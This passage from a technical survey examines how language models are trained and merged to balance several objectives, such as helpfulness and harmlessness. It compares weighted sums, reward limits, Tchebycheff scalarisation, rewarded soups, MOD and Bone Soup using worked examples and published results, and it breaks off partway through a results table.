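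The main argument for limiting the choice of weights is that the person who chooses them may not be the one who gets hurt. Someone who wants help with a fraud would gladly give up harmlessness, but the victims have no say in the weights. Hayes and colleagues add that many people may find it unacceptable to combine ethical considerations with objectives such as economic gains in one reward. Even Rame and colleagues, who designed rewarded soups to give users more choice, favour "personalization within bounds". They suggest that models fine-tuned on carefully inspected rewards could set these bounds.

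The argument for an adjustable weight is that people disagree about what counts as harmful. Rame and colleagues note that some developers have emphasised harmless answers, while others have asked for helpful ones that don't evade the question. A limit that suits the general public might stop a doctor from getting a frank answer about overdoses. A fixed limit also leaves the decision to the developer, and Hayes and colleagues warn against letting engineers decide important trade-offs.

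A limit seems more justified where an answer could seriously harm other people, and a weight for matters such as bluntness or tone. A system can have both, with a minimum level of harmlessness and free choice above it. A merged model needs no retraining for this, because the developer can measure harmlessness at many merging coefficients and withdraw the merges that fall below the minimum.

Requiring a minimum weight on an objective is a poor substitute for requiring a minimum reward. In the two-parameter example, suppose r₂ stands for harmlessness and must be at least −5. This rules out every merge with a coefficient above 0.5 on the first specialised model. Requiring a weight of at least 0.2 on harmlessness would still allow a rewarded soup with λ = μ to have r₂ = −12.8.

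The order of averaging matters here too, because Safe RLHF limits the average cost. If 99 per cent of a model's answers have a cost of −1 and the rest have a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which is within a limit of zero. Hayes and colleagues reject such trade-offs. They argue, for example, that a reservoir's operators shouldn't consider a policy with some chance of emptying it onto the town below, even if the policy's other outcomes are optimal. For severe harms, an evaluator should therefore report how often they occur as well as the average.

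### When a combined score improves and an objective gets worse

A combined score can also hide problems during training. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, studied cases in which training on a combined score improved some objectives while others got worse. They compared nine existing methods, five that combine the rewards and four that combine the parameter updates derived from them. The experiments used six datasets and nine language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

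For mathematics problems, the objectives were accuracy, conciseness and clarity. Lu and Jiang counted a run as showing interference if one objective fell below its peak by more than noise and more than 15 per cent of its range while another improved. They ran the nine methods and one of their own on three small models. Interference occurred in 19 of the 30 runs, and accuracy was the objective that fell each time. Other tasks showed similar patterns with a plain weighted sum.

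| Task | What improved | What got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | clarity and conciseness | accuracy, from a peak of 0.50 to 0.36 |
| Writing code | conciseness, with programs shrinking from 73 to 19 tokens | share of programs passing their tests, from 0.565 to 0.424 |
| Summarising news | faithfulness to the article | coverage of its content, from 0.241 to 0.054 |
| Following instructions | obeying stated constraints, up by 0.19 | helpfulness, down by 0.04 |

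The news summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. A four-token summary has few errors because it contains almost no information, so a high faithfulness score alone would be misleading. The fall in helpfulness is less convincing because it is only slightly larger than the variation between runs. Accuracy in mathematics ended 0.34 above its level before training, so training on the combined score lost only part of an earlier gain.

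Some of that loss might have happened anyway, because reinforcement learning can be unstable. To check, Lu and Jiang trained one of the models on accuracy alone. Its final accuracy was 0.535, compared with 0.359 when it was trained on all three objectives. Its accuracy also fell less from its peak, by 0.059 instead of 0.141. Most of the decline therefore came from training on the objectives together.

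Lu and Jiang offer a partial explanation. For a small training step of size η on a combined score s, the average reward on objective k changes by approximately

η × Cov(rₖ, s)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if answers with higher combined scores also tend to have higher rewards on objective k. Suppose a model gives either a long, correct answer or a short, wrong one. The long answer's rewards are 1 for accuracy, 0.2 for conciseness and 0.6 for clarity, and the short answer's are 0, 1 and 1. At equal weights, their combined scores are 0.60 and 0.67. Training therefore favours the short answer, and the combined score rises at every step while accuracy falls towards zero.

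Negative covariance doesn't explain all the results. In the mathematics runs, it occurred for fewer than 1 per cent of prompts, yet accuracy still fell from its peak. The formula describes only one small step, and Lu and Jiang suggest that longer training can also stall near solutions that favour the easier objectives. Interference also depended heavily on the model, as 18 of the 19 runs with interference used the two Qwen2.5 models and only one used Qwen3-1.7B.

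Changing the formula didn't solve the problem. One of the nine methods enforces limits, as Safe RLHF does, and another focuses on the objective furthest behind, much as max-min does. On one Qwen2.5 model, both ended with an accuracy of about 0.44. This was well above the plain weighted sum's accuracy but at least 0.10 below their own peaks, and their answers were three to four times as long.

Lu and Jiang's method, COVER, monitors the covariance for each objective and raises an objective's weight when its covariance drops below a target. At the highest target for accuracy, it raised final accuracy on the same model from 0.358 to 0.435, but conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859. It also failed to prevent the collapse in news summaries. COVER still trains on a weighted sum, so its partial success supports monitoring each objective separately but not abandoning weighted sums.

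These results apply most directly to MORLHF and Bone Soup, which train on mixtures of rewards. A rewarded soup avoids such training, but the same conflict may arise during merging. Lu and Jiang's model trained only for conciseness had zero accuracy, and they didn't test whether merging it with an accurate model would give a useful compromise.

### Choosing one model

Defenders of weighted sums can accept much of this criticism. A developer who has looked at every objective must still choose a model, and Roijers and colleagues themselves say that such a choice implies a single utility. Weights also work well with limits, because the weighted sum then only has to rank the models that meet the limits. In the example of P, Q and R, a harmlessness limit of 5 removes P, no matter how helpful it becomes, and any weight above one third on helpfulness then selects Q.

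There is also some evidence that merging can help users whose preferences aren't a weighted sum of the training rewards. In their image-captioning test, Rame and colleagues used BLEU1 and ROUGE as the training rewards, but also scored the merged models on other measures. One was BLEU2, which counts matching pairs of words where BLEU1 counts single words. None of these measures is a weighted sum of the two rewards, yet the merged models consistently scored better on them than either of the models they were made from.

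The best coefficient depended on the measure, and for BLEU2 it put most of the weight on the model trained for BLEU1. A user who cares about a measure like BLEU2 therefore needs a system that tries several merges and scores each one on that measure. The measures in this test were also similar to the training rewards, since all of them compare a caption with human-written captions. Requiring every response to be both helpful and safe is a very different kind of preference, and the captioning results give little reason to expect that merging two specialised models would satisfy it.

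## Whether weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal model

The classical objection to weighted sums is that some Pareto-optimal models don't have the best score under any set of weights, so a developer who trains on every possible set and keeps the best-scoring model each time would still miss them. Suppose only three models are available, with average rewards of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). The balanced model is Pareto-optimal, because each of the others is worse than it on one objective. If each user's weights sum to 1, the balanced model scores 0.4 for every user. But one of the two weights must be at least 0.5, so one of the extreme models always scores at least 0.5 and beats it.

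On a chart of the two rewards, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and a higher sum moves the line outwards. The best model is the last one the line touches on its way out. Changing the weights tilts the line. If the front bulges outwards everywhere, tilting the line makes each point in turn the last one touched. If the front has a dent, the last point touched jumps from one side of the dent to the other and is never at the bottom.

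A region is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Here, a front is called convex if the region on and below it is convex, so the front has no dents. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, noted that weighted sums produce points from all parts of the front only if the front is convex. Boyd and Vandenberghe's textbook *Convex Optimization* covers the same limitation. Lin, Zhen and colleagues (2019), in *Pareto Multi-Task Learning*, cite the book in support of a small demonstration on an artificial example with a dented front, where 100 runs with random weights failed to cover the front. Ten runs of their own method, which confines each run to a different range of trade-offs, found solutions spread widely along it.

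When weighted sums miss the balanced model, a user with linear preferences is no worse off, because they would prefer one of the extremes. The omission matters to a user who needs at least 0.3 on both objectives and to a developer who wants to know what choices exist.

### Filling a dent by randomising

The standard reply is that the three models are not the only options. A system could toss a coin for each prompt and answer with one extreme model or the other. Its average rewards would be (0.5, 0.5), which dominates (0.4, 0.4). The balanced model would then no longer be Pareto-optimal, and weighted sums would be right to ignore it. (Some users, as the previous section explained, would still dislike the coin toss because they need both qualities in every response.)

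Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) generalized this reply in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a random policy gives each action a probability. For more than a decade, researchers had believed that the set of average rewards such policies can attain could have dents. Lu and colleagues proved that the set is convex, even for policies that consider only the current situation and can't choose one policy at random at the start and follow it throughout. Every point on the Pareto front therefore has the best weighted score for some set of weights.

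The proof is easy to see for a language model that gives one answer to each prompt. Its average reward is the sum of each answer's reward times that answer's probability. If a third model gives every answer the probability a × (its probability under the first model) + (1 − a) × (its probability under the second), its average rewards are

r(mixture) = a r(first) + (1 − a) r(second)

for every objective at once. The mixture can also write word by word, as language models do. At each step it averages the two models' predictions for the next token, giving more weight to the model that was more likely to have written the text so far.

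Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, state the result more precisely. If policies may be random and every weight is positive, the best-scoring policies for all possible weights are exactly the Pareto-optimal ones. Allowing zero weights adds some policies that are only weakly Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy beats them on every objective at once. For deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same situation, Qiu and colleagues prove only that positive weights lead to Pareto-optimal policies, and the weights may miss some. In the example of the three models, they miss the balanced model, which is Pareto-optimal without the coin toss because neither extreme dominates it.

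According to Grand-Clément's lecture notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), the result requires actions to have the same consequences whichever objective is being scored. Text generation meets this condition because adding a token to an answer produces the same longer text no matter which reward model scores it.

Randomness may also matter less for language models than the small example suggests. Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts, each allowing three answers with the rewards above. A deterministic model could give the first answer to 500 prompts and the second to the other 500, for an average of exactly (0.5, 0.5). With many prompts, a model can get almost the same average rewards by varying its answers across prompts as by choosing them at random. The argument depends instead on the model being able to give any answer to any prompt, which merged models can't do.

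### Why merged models are a different case

Merges of two specialised models lie on one line in parameter space, and their average rewards trace a single curve. Averaging the models' parameters doesn't generally average the probabilities of their answers, so the coin-toss mixture of the two models is usually not among the merges. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the merges on their own.

The working hypothesis of Rame and colleagues rules out some dents in the curve, because it places every merge on or beyond the straight line between the two end models. For example, if those models have rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1), a merge between them can't have rewards of (0.4, 0.4). The curve can still have a dent further along, as these invented figures show.

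| Coefficient on the first model | Lowest rewards the hypothesis allows | Rewards of the merge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 0.75 | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.80, 0.60) |
| 0.5 | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.65, 0.65) |
| 0.25 | (0.25, 0.75) | (0.60, 0.80) |
| 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

No merge in the table dominates another, and each reward rises with its weight, so rank agreement would be perfect. Yet no weights select the equal merge, because it scores 0.65 for every user while one of its two neighbours always scores at least 0.70.

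There would be no dents if the hypothesis held between every pair of merges, not only between the two ends, because some merge would then always match or beat any coin-toss mixture of two others. Quadratic rewards with a single peak satisfy this stronger condition, so weighted sums can find every merge in the two-parameter example, although the merges fall short of the true front. The optimality proofs for rewarded soups assume quadratic rewards, an assumption that Li, Ju and Shroff (2025) describe as highly restrictive in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*.

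Dents can also appear when a single network is too small to learn all its tasks well. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) analyses a simple network that learns several prediction tasks at once. The tasks share one layer of features, and each has its own output layer. If there are at least as many features as tasks, the network can do every task as well as possible, and the front shrinks to one point. With fewer features, the tasks compete for them.

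Hu and colleagues proved that, for three tasks and one shared feature, the attainable results form four curved surfaces. The most balanced compromise can lie in a valley where surfaces meet. A weighted sum can't reach it because, whatever the weights, a point further up one of the surfaces scores better. The whole front lies on one surface only if flipping the signs of some tasks' targets can make every pair of tasks non-negatively correlated. This is always possible with two tasks but not always with three.

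In a small example, the ideal predictions for three tasks each have a correlation of −0.2 with the others. Flipping the signs of the predictions cannot make all three correlations positive. The best balanced feature captures 36 per cent of what is predictable in each task, and no other feature dominates it. At equal weights, however, a feature that captures 60 per cent of two tasks and none of the third scores higher, with a total of 120 per cent against 108. Changing the weights doesn't help, because a feature devoted to the most heavily weighted task then beats the balanced one. Hu and colleagues suggest randomising between networks as a remedy. Here, choosing at random among the three features that each leave out one task captures 40 per cent of every task on average.

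It is unclear how far this result applies to language models. The network had only linear layers and a separate output for each task, so enough capacity removed the conflict between tasks entirely. Helpfulness and harmlessness are both measured on the same answer, so some conflict would remain in a model of any size. Greater capacity should still reduce dents in the Pareto front, because it brings a model closer to the freedom that the theorem assumes. Merging removes much of this freedom, since a merge of two large models still has only one adjustable number.

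*A Tale of Two Problems* (Zhang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent report of trouble with weighted sums in language models. It studies bilevel learning, in which one optimisation problem sits inside another. The inner problem fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, on two sets of training data, one with highly rated answers and one with poorly rated answers. The outer problem decided how much each set should count. The researchers measured the model's loss on answers chosen for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and in each run they put a weight of 0.96 on one criterion and 0.01 on each of the others. Two existing algorithms that used weighted sums responded in what the paper calls a "highly irregular" way, and the favoured criterion did not always do best.

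Zhang and colleagues attribute these results to the non-convexity of the problem, which could mean either that the front has dents or that the training problem is non-convex in the model's parameters, making the best solution hard to find. Dents can't easily explain the results. Improving any other criterion raised the weighted sum only about a hundredth as much as improving the favoured one by the same amount, so the model with the best weighted sum must be close to the best attainable on the favoured criterion, whatever the shape of the front. It seems more likely that the algorithms failed to find that model. The comparison is also weak evidence about dents in the fronts of merged models, because it involved no merging and changed the training algorithm along with the scoring formula.

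### Reaching every point without controlling the choice

Even where weighted sums can reach the whole front, a user may be unable to steer along it. Take the two extreme models again and let the system choose the first with probability p. The average rewards are (p, 1 − p), which form a straight front, and the score for a user with weight μ on the first objective is

μp + (1 − μ)(1 − p) = (1 − μ) + (2μ − 1)p

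At μ = 0.5, p disappears from the score, so all the mixtures tie and training could return any of them. At μ = 0.51 the best choice is p = 1, and at 0.49 it is p = 0. This is consistent with the theorem, since every mixture is optimal at μ = 0.5, but no choice of weights favors a particular mixture between the two extremes. The agents that He and colleagues trained on a weighted sum in their fishing game behaved in much the same way.

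Lu and colleagues show that this behaviour is typical. The attainable rewards form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and sharp corners, and the corners are deterministic policies. Almost every choice of weights selects a corner. Weights can select the random policies on a flat side only if they match its slope exactly, and the slightest error selects a corner instead.

Averaging over many prompts can make the jumps smaller. If the best answer changes at μ = 0.3 for one prompt and at 0.6 for another, the average rewards change in smaller steps as the user moves the weight. The jumps are largest when the trade-off is similar for every prompt.

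The KL penalty softens them further. The earlier formula for the ideal fine-tuned model carries over to several objectives, with the weighted sum of rewards in place of the single reward, as *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows. Suppose that one prompt has two possible responses, with rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1), and that the starting model picks each half the time. After training, the probability of the first response is

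p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2μ − 1)/β))

| Weight on the first objective | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.73 |

With a weak penalty (β = 0.1), the weights act almost like a switch. Near the middle, a change of 0.01 in the weight moves the probability by about 5 percentage points, compared with half a point at β = 1. The stronger penalty (β = 1) gives smooth control over a narrow range, so even a user who cares only about the first objective gets the other response 27 per cent of the time. At β = 0.5, the probability happens to follow the weight closely around the middle. Doubling both rewards has the same effect on p as halving β, so the right value of β depends on the units of reward, and 0.5 is not a general recommendation.

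The starting model also matters. If it picks the first response 90 per cent of the time and β = 1, a user who puts all the weight on the second objective still gets the first response 77 per cent of the time. At β = 0.1, the same user almost always gets the second. Two systems trained on the same rewards can respond very differently to the same weights, so an evaluator should check β before comparing their controllability.

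Lu and colleagues proved a general version of the smoothing effect for a bonus on randomness. This bonus is equivalent to the KL penalty when the starting model gives every response the same probability. It rounds off the flat sides, so each set of weights has one best outcome, and a small change in the weights changes that outcome only slightly. They tested four strengths of bonus on a simulated one-legged robot. Stronger bonuses made training faster and more stable, but the strongest reduced final performance.

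In the three-response example, the penalty causes such a loss by keeping some probability on the balanced response. If the starting model produces the responses with rewards (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) equally often, a user with equal weights gets average rewards of about (0.48, 0.48) at β = 0.1 and (0.47, 0.47) at β = 1, both below (0.5, 0.5).

A rewarded soup that sets λ = μ avoids the switch in another way, because it never searches for the model with the highest score and its parameters change gradually with λ. On a straight front, this could give users finer control than training a separate model for each set of weights. However, users with linear preferences would get less reward than they would from a model at one of the ends.

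### Tchebycheff scalarisation

Another solution is to replace the weighted sum. Tchebycheff scalarisation (some authors write Chebyshev) starts from an ideal point, whose coordinates are the best attainable rewards on each objective taken alone. Usually no model reaches this point. The method looks for the policy π whose largest weighted distance from it is as small as possible:

minimise over π: max over i of μᵢ(zᵢ* + ι − rᵢ(π))

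Here zᵢ* is the best attainable reward on objective i, and ι is a small positive constant. Only the objective with the largest weighted shortfall counts, so doing very well on one objective can't compensate for neglecting another.

For the three models at the start of this section, the ideal point is (1, 1). At equal weights, and ignoring ι, the largest weighted distance is 0.5 for each extreme model and 0.3 for the balanced model, so the balanced model is selected. The same is true for any weight between 0.375 and 0.625 on the first objective. On the straight front of mixtures, the two weighted distances are μ(1 − p) and (1 − μ)p. Their maximum is smallest where they are equal, which is at p = μ. Each weight therefore selects exactly one mixture, and the average rewards change continuously with the weight. For example, a user who asks for 0.6 gets average rewards of (0.6, 0.4).

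Qiu and colleagues prove that as the weights range over all positive values, this method's solutions include every Pareto-optimal policy, whether or not policies may be random. If the solution for some weights is unique, it is Pareto-optimal. They also show that for each Pareto-optimal policy, there are weights for which every solution earns the same rewards as that policy, so finding any one of those solutions is enough.

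One of the method's drawbacks is that some of its solutions are only weakly Pareto-optimal. Qiu and colleagues give an example that includes two options with rewards of (0.8, 0.7) and (0.8, 0.2), where the ideal point is (0.8, 0.7). If ι = 0.01 and the weights are 0.99 and 0.01, both options have a largest weighted distance of 0.0099. The method may then return the second, although the first is better on one objective and equal on the other. Qiu and colleagues analyse a smoothed formula that separates such options according to the weights.

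Training is also harder, because the maximum has sharp corners where the worst objective changes, and these make ordinary gradient methods unreliable. Qiu and colleagues address this by rewriting the problem as a game in which one part of the algorithm improves the policy while another puts more weight on whichever objective is furthest behind. Their guarantees cover only random policies, and they leave open how to find deterministic ones efficiently. For large neural networks, finding the true optimum may be infeasible anyway. Hairi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use the Chebyshev formula to look for Pareto-stationary solutions, from which no small step improves every objective. Zhang and colleagues do the same in their bilevel experiments.

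These difficulties mostly disappear when the task is to choose among existing merges. A developer can measure the rewards at many values of λ and pick the merge with the smallest maximum, without computing gradients. The specialised models already provide an estimate of the ideal point. In the two-parameter example with equal weights, this rule selects the merge with rewards of about −3 on both objectives, which the plain weighted sum would not select.

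The units of reward still matter, because multiplying one reward by a constant changes which shortfall is largest. Adding a constant has no effect, since the ideal point moves by the same amount. A user whose preferences are linear will sometimes be worse off. In the fishing game, for example, a weight of 0.6 leads to a 60–40 split, when putting everything on the first objective would score higher for that user.

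### Looking for dents

Nobody can tell from the theorems alone whether real merged models have dented fronts, but a developer could measure it. The test would build merges at many coefficients, measure their average rewards and discard any merge that another dominates. For each remaining merge j, it would then calculate

depth(j) = max over w of min over i of [Σₖ wₖrᵢ(k) − rᵢ(j)]

Here rᵢ(k) is the average reward of merge k on objective i, and wₖ is the probability of choosing merge k in a random mixture, with the probabilities summing to 1. The depth of a merge is the largest amount by which some random mixture would improve every objective at once. It is 0.1 for the balanced model at (0.4, 0.4) and 0.05 for the equal merge at (0.65, 0.65). If the depth is zero for every merge, the tested front has no dents. The rewards should be on a common scale, or the depth will mostly reflect the objective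 with the smallest scale.

Noise could easily produce false dents. In the two-parameter example, the merges have no dents, but when the coefficients are 0.1 apart, each merge's first reward is only 0.08 above its two neighbours' average, on a scale from −8 to 0. A measurement error of 0.1 could hide this margin. At a spacing of 0.3 the margin grows to 0.72, so the test should also compare merges that are far apart. As when measuring the mapping shortfall, the developer should choose the best mixture on one set of prompts and measure the dent's depth on another.

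MORLHF models can't replace the merges in this test. Apart from the effect of the KL penalty, successful training on a weighted sum leads to a point that the straight line can touch, so a chart of MORLHF models would show no dents even if the true front had them. To find out whether good models exist inside a dent, a developer would have to train models with the Tchebycheff formula, or by maximising one reward while keeping the other above a minimum.

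## Whether merged models match models trained for each trade-off

Merging takes less compute than training a new model on each user's weighted reward, but the merged model may earn less of that reward. The true Pareto front is unknown, so researchers estimate this loss by comparing merged models with a few MORLHF models, sometimes only one for each pair of objectives. "Pareto-optimal" in this literature therefore usually means that none of these comparison models dominates the merged ones.

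If even one MORLHF model dominates a merge, then, leaving noise aside, the merge isn't Pareto-optimal. But a merge that none of the tested models dominates may still fall well short of models that nobody has trained. Measures that start from a reference front have the same limitation. *Beyond Compromise* (2026), which compares a new training method with rewarded soups and other methods, uses inverted generational distance, the average distance from points on a reference front to the nearest model in a set. If the reference front consists of the best models found so far, this measure can show only how close a method comes to its competitors.

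### Rewarded soups against separate training

Rame and colleagues based their 2023 method on the two working hypotheses described earlier. The first is that a merged model's reward is at least the weighted average of the specialised models' rewards, and the second is that the merged models cover the Pareto front. To test these hypotheses on text, they made rewarded soups from LLaMA-7B, an early open language model, usually with two reward models. For summaries of news articles and Reddit posts, they also trained a separate model at each of several preference weights. For most other text tasks, they trained only one comparison model, on the average of the two rewards.

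Hypervolume here is measured from an ideal point above the front, so it is the area that the models do not reach, and a lower value is better.

| Test | Rewarded soup | Separately trained models |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit summaries | 1.176 | 1.186 |
| Image captions | 0.140 | 0.140 |

On news, the merges missed about 8 per cent more area than the separately trained models. On Reddit they missed about 1 per cent less, and on captions the two methods tied. In the tasks with a single comparison model, the merged front passed through or near that model's rewards. These results are good evidence that merging nearly matched separate training, but they don't show that either method came close to the best attainable models.

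In a test with simulated walking humanoids, a model trained on an equal mixture of two rewards did slightly better than the front formed by merging models specialised for each reward. Both rewards were speed minus a penalty for forceful movements, with penalty strengths of 0 and 1, so the equal mixture had a strength of 0.5.

Image generation gave the opposite result. Rame and colleagues used two reward models for aesthetic quality, and the merges had a better front than the models trained separately for each trade-off. Mixing 10 or 20 per cent of the second specialised model into the first even raised the first model's score on its own reward, so training had not found the best attainable model for that reward. The models trained for each trade-off were probably imperfect too, so a merge that matches them may still fall short of the best attainable trade-off.

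A tie can also mean that neither method gained much. In a task of locating small, medium and large objects in pictures, training on all three rewards together gave about the same accuracy as the starting model, and so did merging the three specialised models with equal weights.

### Combining predictions instead of parameters

In the captioning test, Rame and colleagues found that averaging the specialised models' predictions worked better than averaging their parameters, but took twice as much computation as running one model. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, gave a reason to multiply models' predictions instead of averaging them. Their method is MOD, the decoding method in several of the earlier comparisons.

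The argument starts from the formula for the ideal fine-tuned model, in which each answer's probability under the starting model, ρ(y | x), is multiplied by exp(rᵢ/β) and rescaled. Here β is the strength of the KL penalty. If every specialised model πᵢ has this form, raising each one's probabilities to the power of its preference weight and multiplying them gives

Π πᵢ(y | x)^μᵢ ∝ ρ(y | x) exp(Σ μᵢrᵢ(x, y) / β)

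because the weights sum to 1. The right-hand side is the ideal model for the combined reward. In principle, then, a developer can get the exact result that MORLHF aims for from the specialised models alone.

Suppose that the starting model chooses equally between two answers with rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1), and that β = 1. The model specialised for the first reward gives the first answer a probability of 0.73, and the model specialised for the second gives it 0.27. Raising each model's probabilities to its weight, 0.7 or 0.3, and multiplying them for each answer gives products in a ratio of about 1.49 to 1, so the merged model gives the first answer a probability of 0.60. A model trained directly on the combined reward gives it the same probability, as shown in the earlier table for this example.

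Nobody can calculate the product for every possible answer, so MOD calculates it one token at a time and picks the token with the highest product. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this approximation may reduce performance.

Averaging parameters doesn't generally have this effect, because a network's predictions aren't linear in its parameters. It does if the models differ only in a final linear layer, in which case merging and MOD are the same. For the general case, Shi and colleagues prove that there are networks, rewards and preference weights for which no merge of the specialised models is the best model. The proof doesn't show how common these cases are or how much reward a user would lose.

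Shi and colleagues also constructed a case in which merging does worse than MOD. They trained one model for relevance and one for factuality, and merging them at first worked about as well as MOD. They then reversed the signs of two matrices in each of the last two layers of one model. The model multiplies the outputs of these matrices, so reversing both leaves its behaviour unchanged, just as (−2) × (−3) equals 2 × 3. But merging averages the weights of the two models, and the average of 2 and −2 is 0. The merges became noticeably worse, while MOD was unaffected. Ordinary fine-tuning from a shared start is unlikely to reverse the signs like this, so the test shows how merging can fail but gives little evidence of how often it does.

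### What the 12.8 per cent gain means

Shi and colleagues highlight a 12.8 per cent gain over a rewarded soup for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, on three equally weighted objectives. The gain looks less impressive in the full figures.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour | Score at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| specialised for helpfulness | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 | 0.11 |
| specialised for harmlessness | −0.83 | 1.62 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
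| specialised for humour | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 | 0.66 |
| rewarded soup | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| MOD | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

The gain is 0.05 points. A user who wanted equal weights on these rewards would do better with the humour model than with either combination. One reason is that MOD's objective is the combined reward minus the KL penalty. Averaging three conflicting rewards leaves less reward to offset the same penalty, so MOD tends to stay closer to the starting model.

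The table also contains a counterexample to the first working hypothesis. The specialised models average 0.31 on harmlessness and 0.60 on humour, but merging them with equal weights gives a model that scores only 0.22 and 0.46.

Shi and colleagues tested ten settings that gave every objective some weight. MOD had the higher weighted sum in seven and the rewarded soup in three, each with a weight of at least 0.4 on helpfulness. At every setting, the soup was more helpful, while MOD was more harmless and more humorous. No result from either method dominates any result from the other. With so few points in three dimensions, a small difference between the fronts could easily go unnoticed, but the results look more like two ways of interpreting the same weights than a clear advantage for MOD.

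With two objectives at a time, MOD's front was clearly better than the rewarded soup's for every pair. MORLHF was better than MOD for harmlessness and humour, but MOD was generally better on Reddit summaries. The Bone Soup team later compared MOD with the rewarded soup, using the same base model and the same reward models for the assistant, but found almost no difference between them.

A less prominent test gives stronger evidence against plain merging, even for models fine-tuned from the same start. Shi and colleagues trained three copies of another model, Mistral-7B, to favour helpful, complex and long answers respectively, stopping early to test the methods on imperfect models. The equal merge scored 39.5 for complexity and 41.9 for length, below all three of the models merged, which scored at least 40.5 and 44.4. MOD scored 41.3 and 45.6, above all three. The team repeated the test with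 three other forms of the penalty, and each time the merge scored below all three models on both measures.

### Bone Soup, step by step

MOD combines the same specialised models in a different way. In Bone Soup, Xie and colleagues still average the models, but they train each one on a mixture of all the rewards, with one reward dominant. They call these backbone models. The method has four steps.

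1. Choose the dominant reward's share, β, between 0.5 and 1. (This β has nothing to do with the KL penalty.) The other rewards split the rest equally.
2. Train one backbone model on each mixture. For two objectives, the columns of the matrix B are the two mixtures:

B = [β, 1 − β; 1 − β, β]

3. When a user supplies weights μ, solve Bλ = μ for the merging coefficients, so λ = B⁻¹μ.
4. Merge the backbone models with these coefficients, then move the result a little further from the starting model.

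The idea behind the third step is that the merge should reproduce the user's weights. If a user wants 0.6 on the first reward, and β is 0.6, the first backbone model already has exactly that mixture and gets a coefficient of 1. For any number of objectives n, the solution is

λᵢ = (μᵢ − γ) / (β − γ), where γ = (1 − β)/(n − 1)

With two objectives and β = 0.6, preference weights of (0.5, 0.5) give merging coefficients of (0.5, 0.5), but preference weights of (1, 0) give coefficients of (3, −2). Merging with (3, −2) starts at the first backbone model and moves away from the second by twice the distance between them. Eight of the usual 11 preference settings require a negative coefficient.

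In a safety test by Shi and colleagues, a rewarded soup with coefficients of (3, −2) produced only one word, repeated. Such coefficients should be less risky with backbone models trained on similar mixtures, because these models should lie much closer together than specialised ones, so the same coefficients move the parameters less far. But β can't be too close to 0.5, because the backbone models then become nearly identical and the coefficients very large.

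The figures below are for the two-parameter example and give the weighted-sum score lost compared with the best attainable model. They leave out the final step away from the starting model.

| Method | Equal weights | All weight on r₁ | All weight on r₂ | Average over all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rewarded soup, λ = μ | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Bone Soup, β = 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
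| Bone Soup, β = 0.6 | 0.0006 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.09 |

Bone Soup exactly matches a model trained for the user's weights when those weights are one of its mixtures, and it does very well between them. It does worst at the ends, where it has to extrapolate while the rewarded soup returns a specialised model. With β = 0.6, it beats the rewarded soup for any weight on r₁ between about 0.11 and 0.89. Its average score over all users is −1.92. Merging the two specialised models gives −1.98 even with the best λ for each user, so the gain comes from the backbone models rather than from a better choice of λ.

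*Merge and Guide* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with the same first author, proves a related result for two quadratic rewards. Each reward falls off equally in every direction from its peak, but one falls off faster than the other. Bone Soup then beats a rewarded soup with λ = μ whenever the user's weight lies within a middle range, which runs from about 0.14 to 0.86 for β = 0.6. In this special case, however, merges of the specialised models already cover the whole Pareto front, so the theorem is about giving users the right merge and is not evidence that the backbone models improve the front.

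### Bone Soup's results

Xie and colleagues tested an assistant and a summariser, both built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. To choose β, they trained the backbone models for a fifth of the usual steps at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and kept the value with the largest hypervolume. Each cell gives the hypervolume, then the inner product, and higher is better for both.

| Test | Rewarded soup | MOD | RiC | Bone Soup |
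|---|---|---|---|---|
| helpfulness and harmlessness | 1.06 / 1.70 | 1.08 / 1.83 | 0.45 / 1.09 | 1.24 / 2.11 |
| helpfulness and humour | 1.12 / 1.89 | 1.09 / 1.85 | 0.66 / 1.52 | 1.24 / 2.06 |
| Reddit summaries | 0.61 / 1.13 | 0.62 / 1.17 | 1.23 / 2.03 | 1.12 / 1.89 |

Bone Soup beat rewarded soup and MOD in all three tests. On the summaries, the prompting method RiC had the largest hypervolume, but its control was less reliable. RiC's models were in a different region of the chart from the others, which suggests that the methods based on reinforcement learning all missed a region of good trade-offs.

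In question answering, with a smaller model called T5-large, Xie and colleagues could also compare merges with MORLHF.

| Pair of objectives | MORLHF | Rewarded soup | Bone Soup |
|---|---|---|---|
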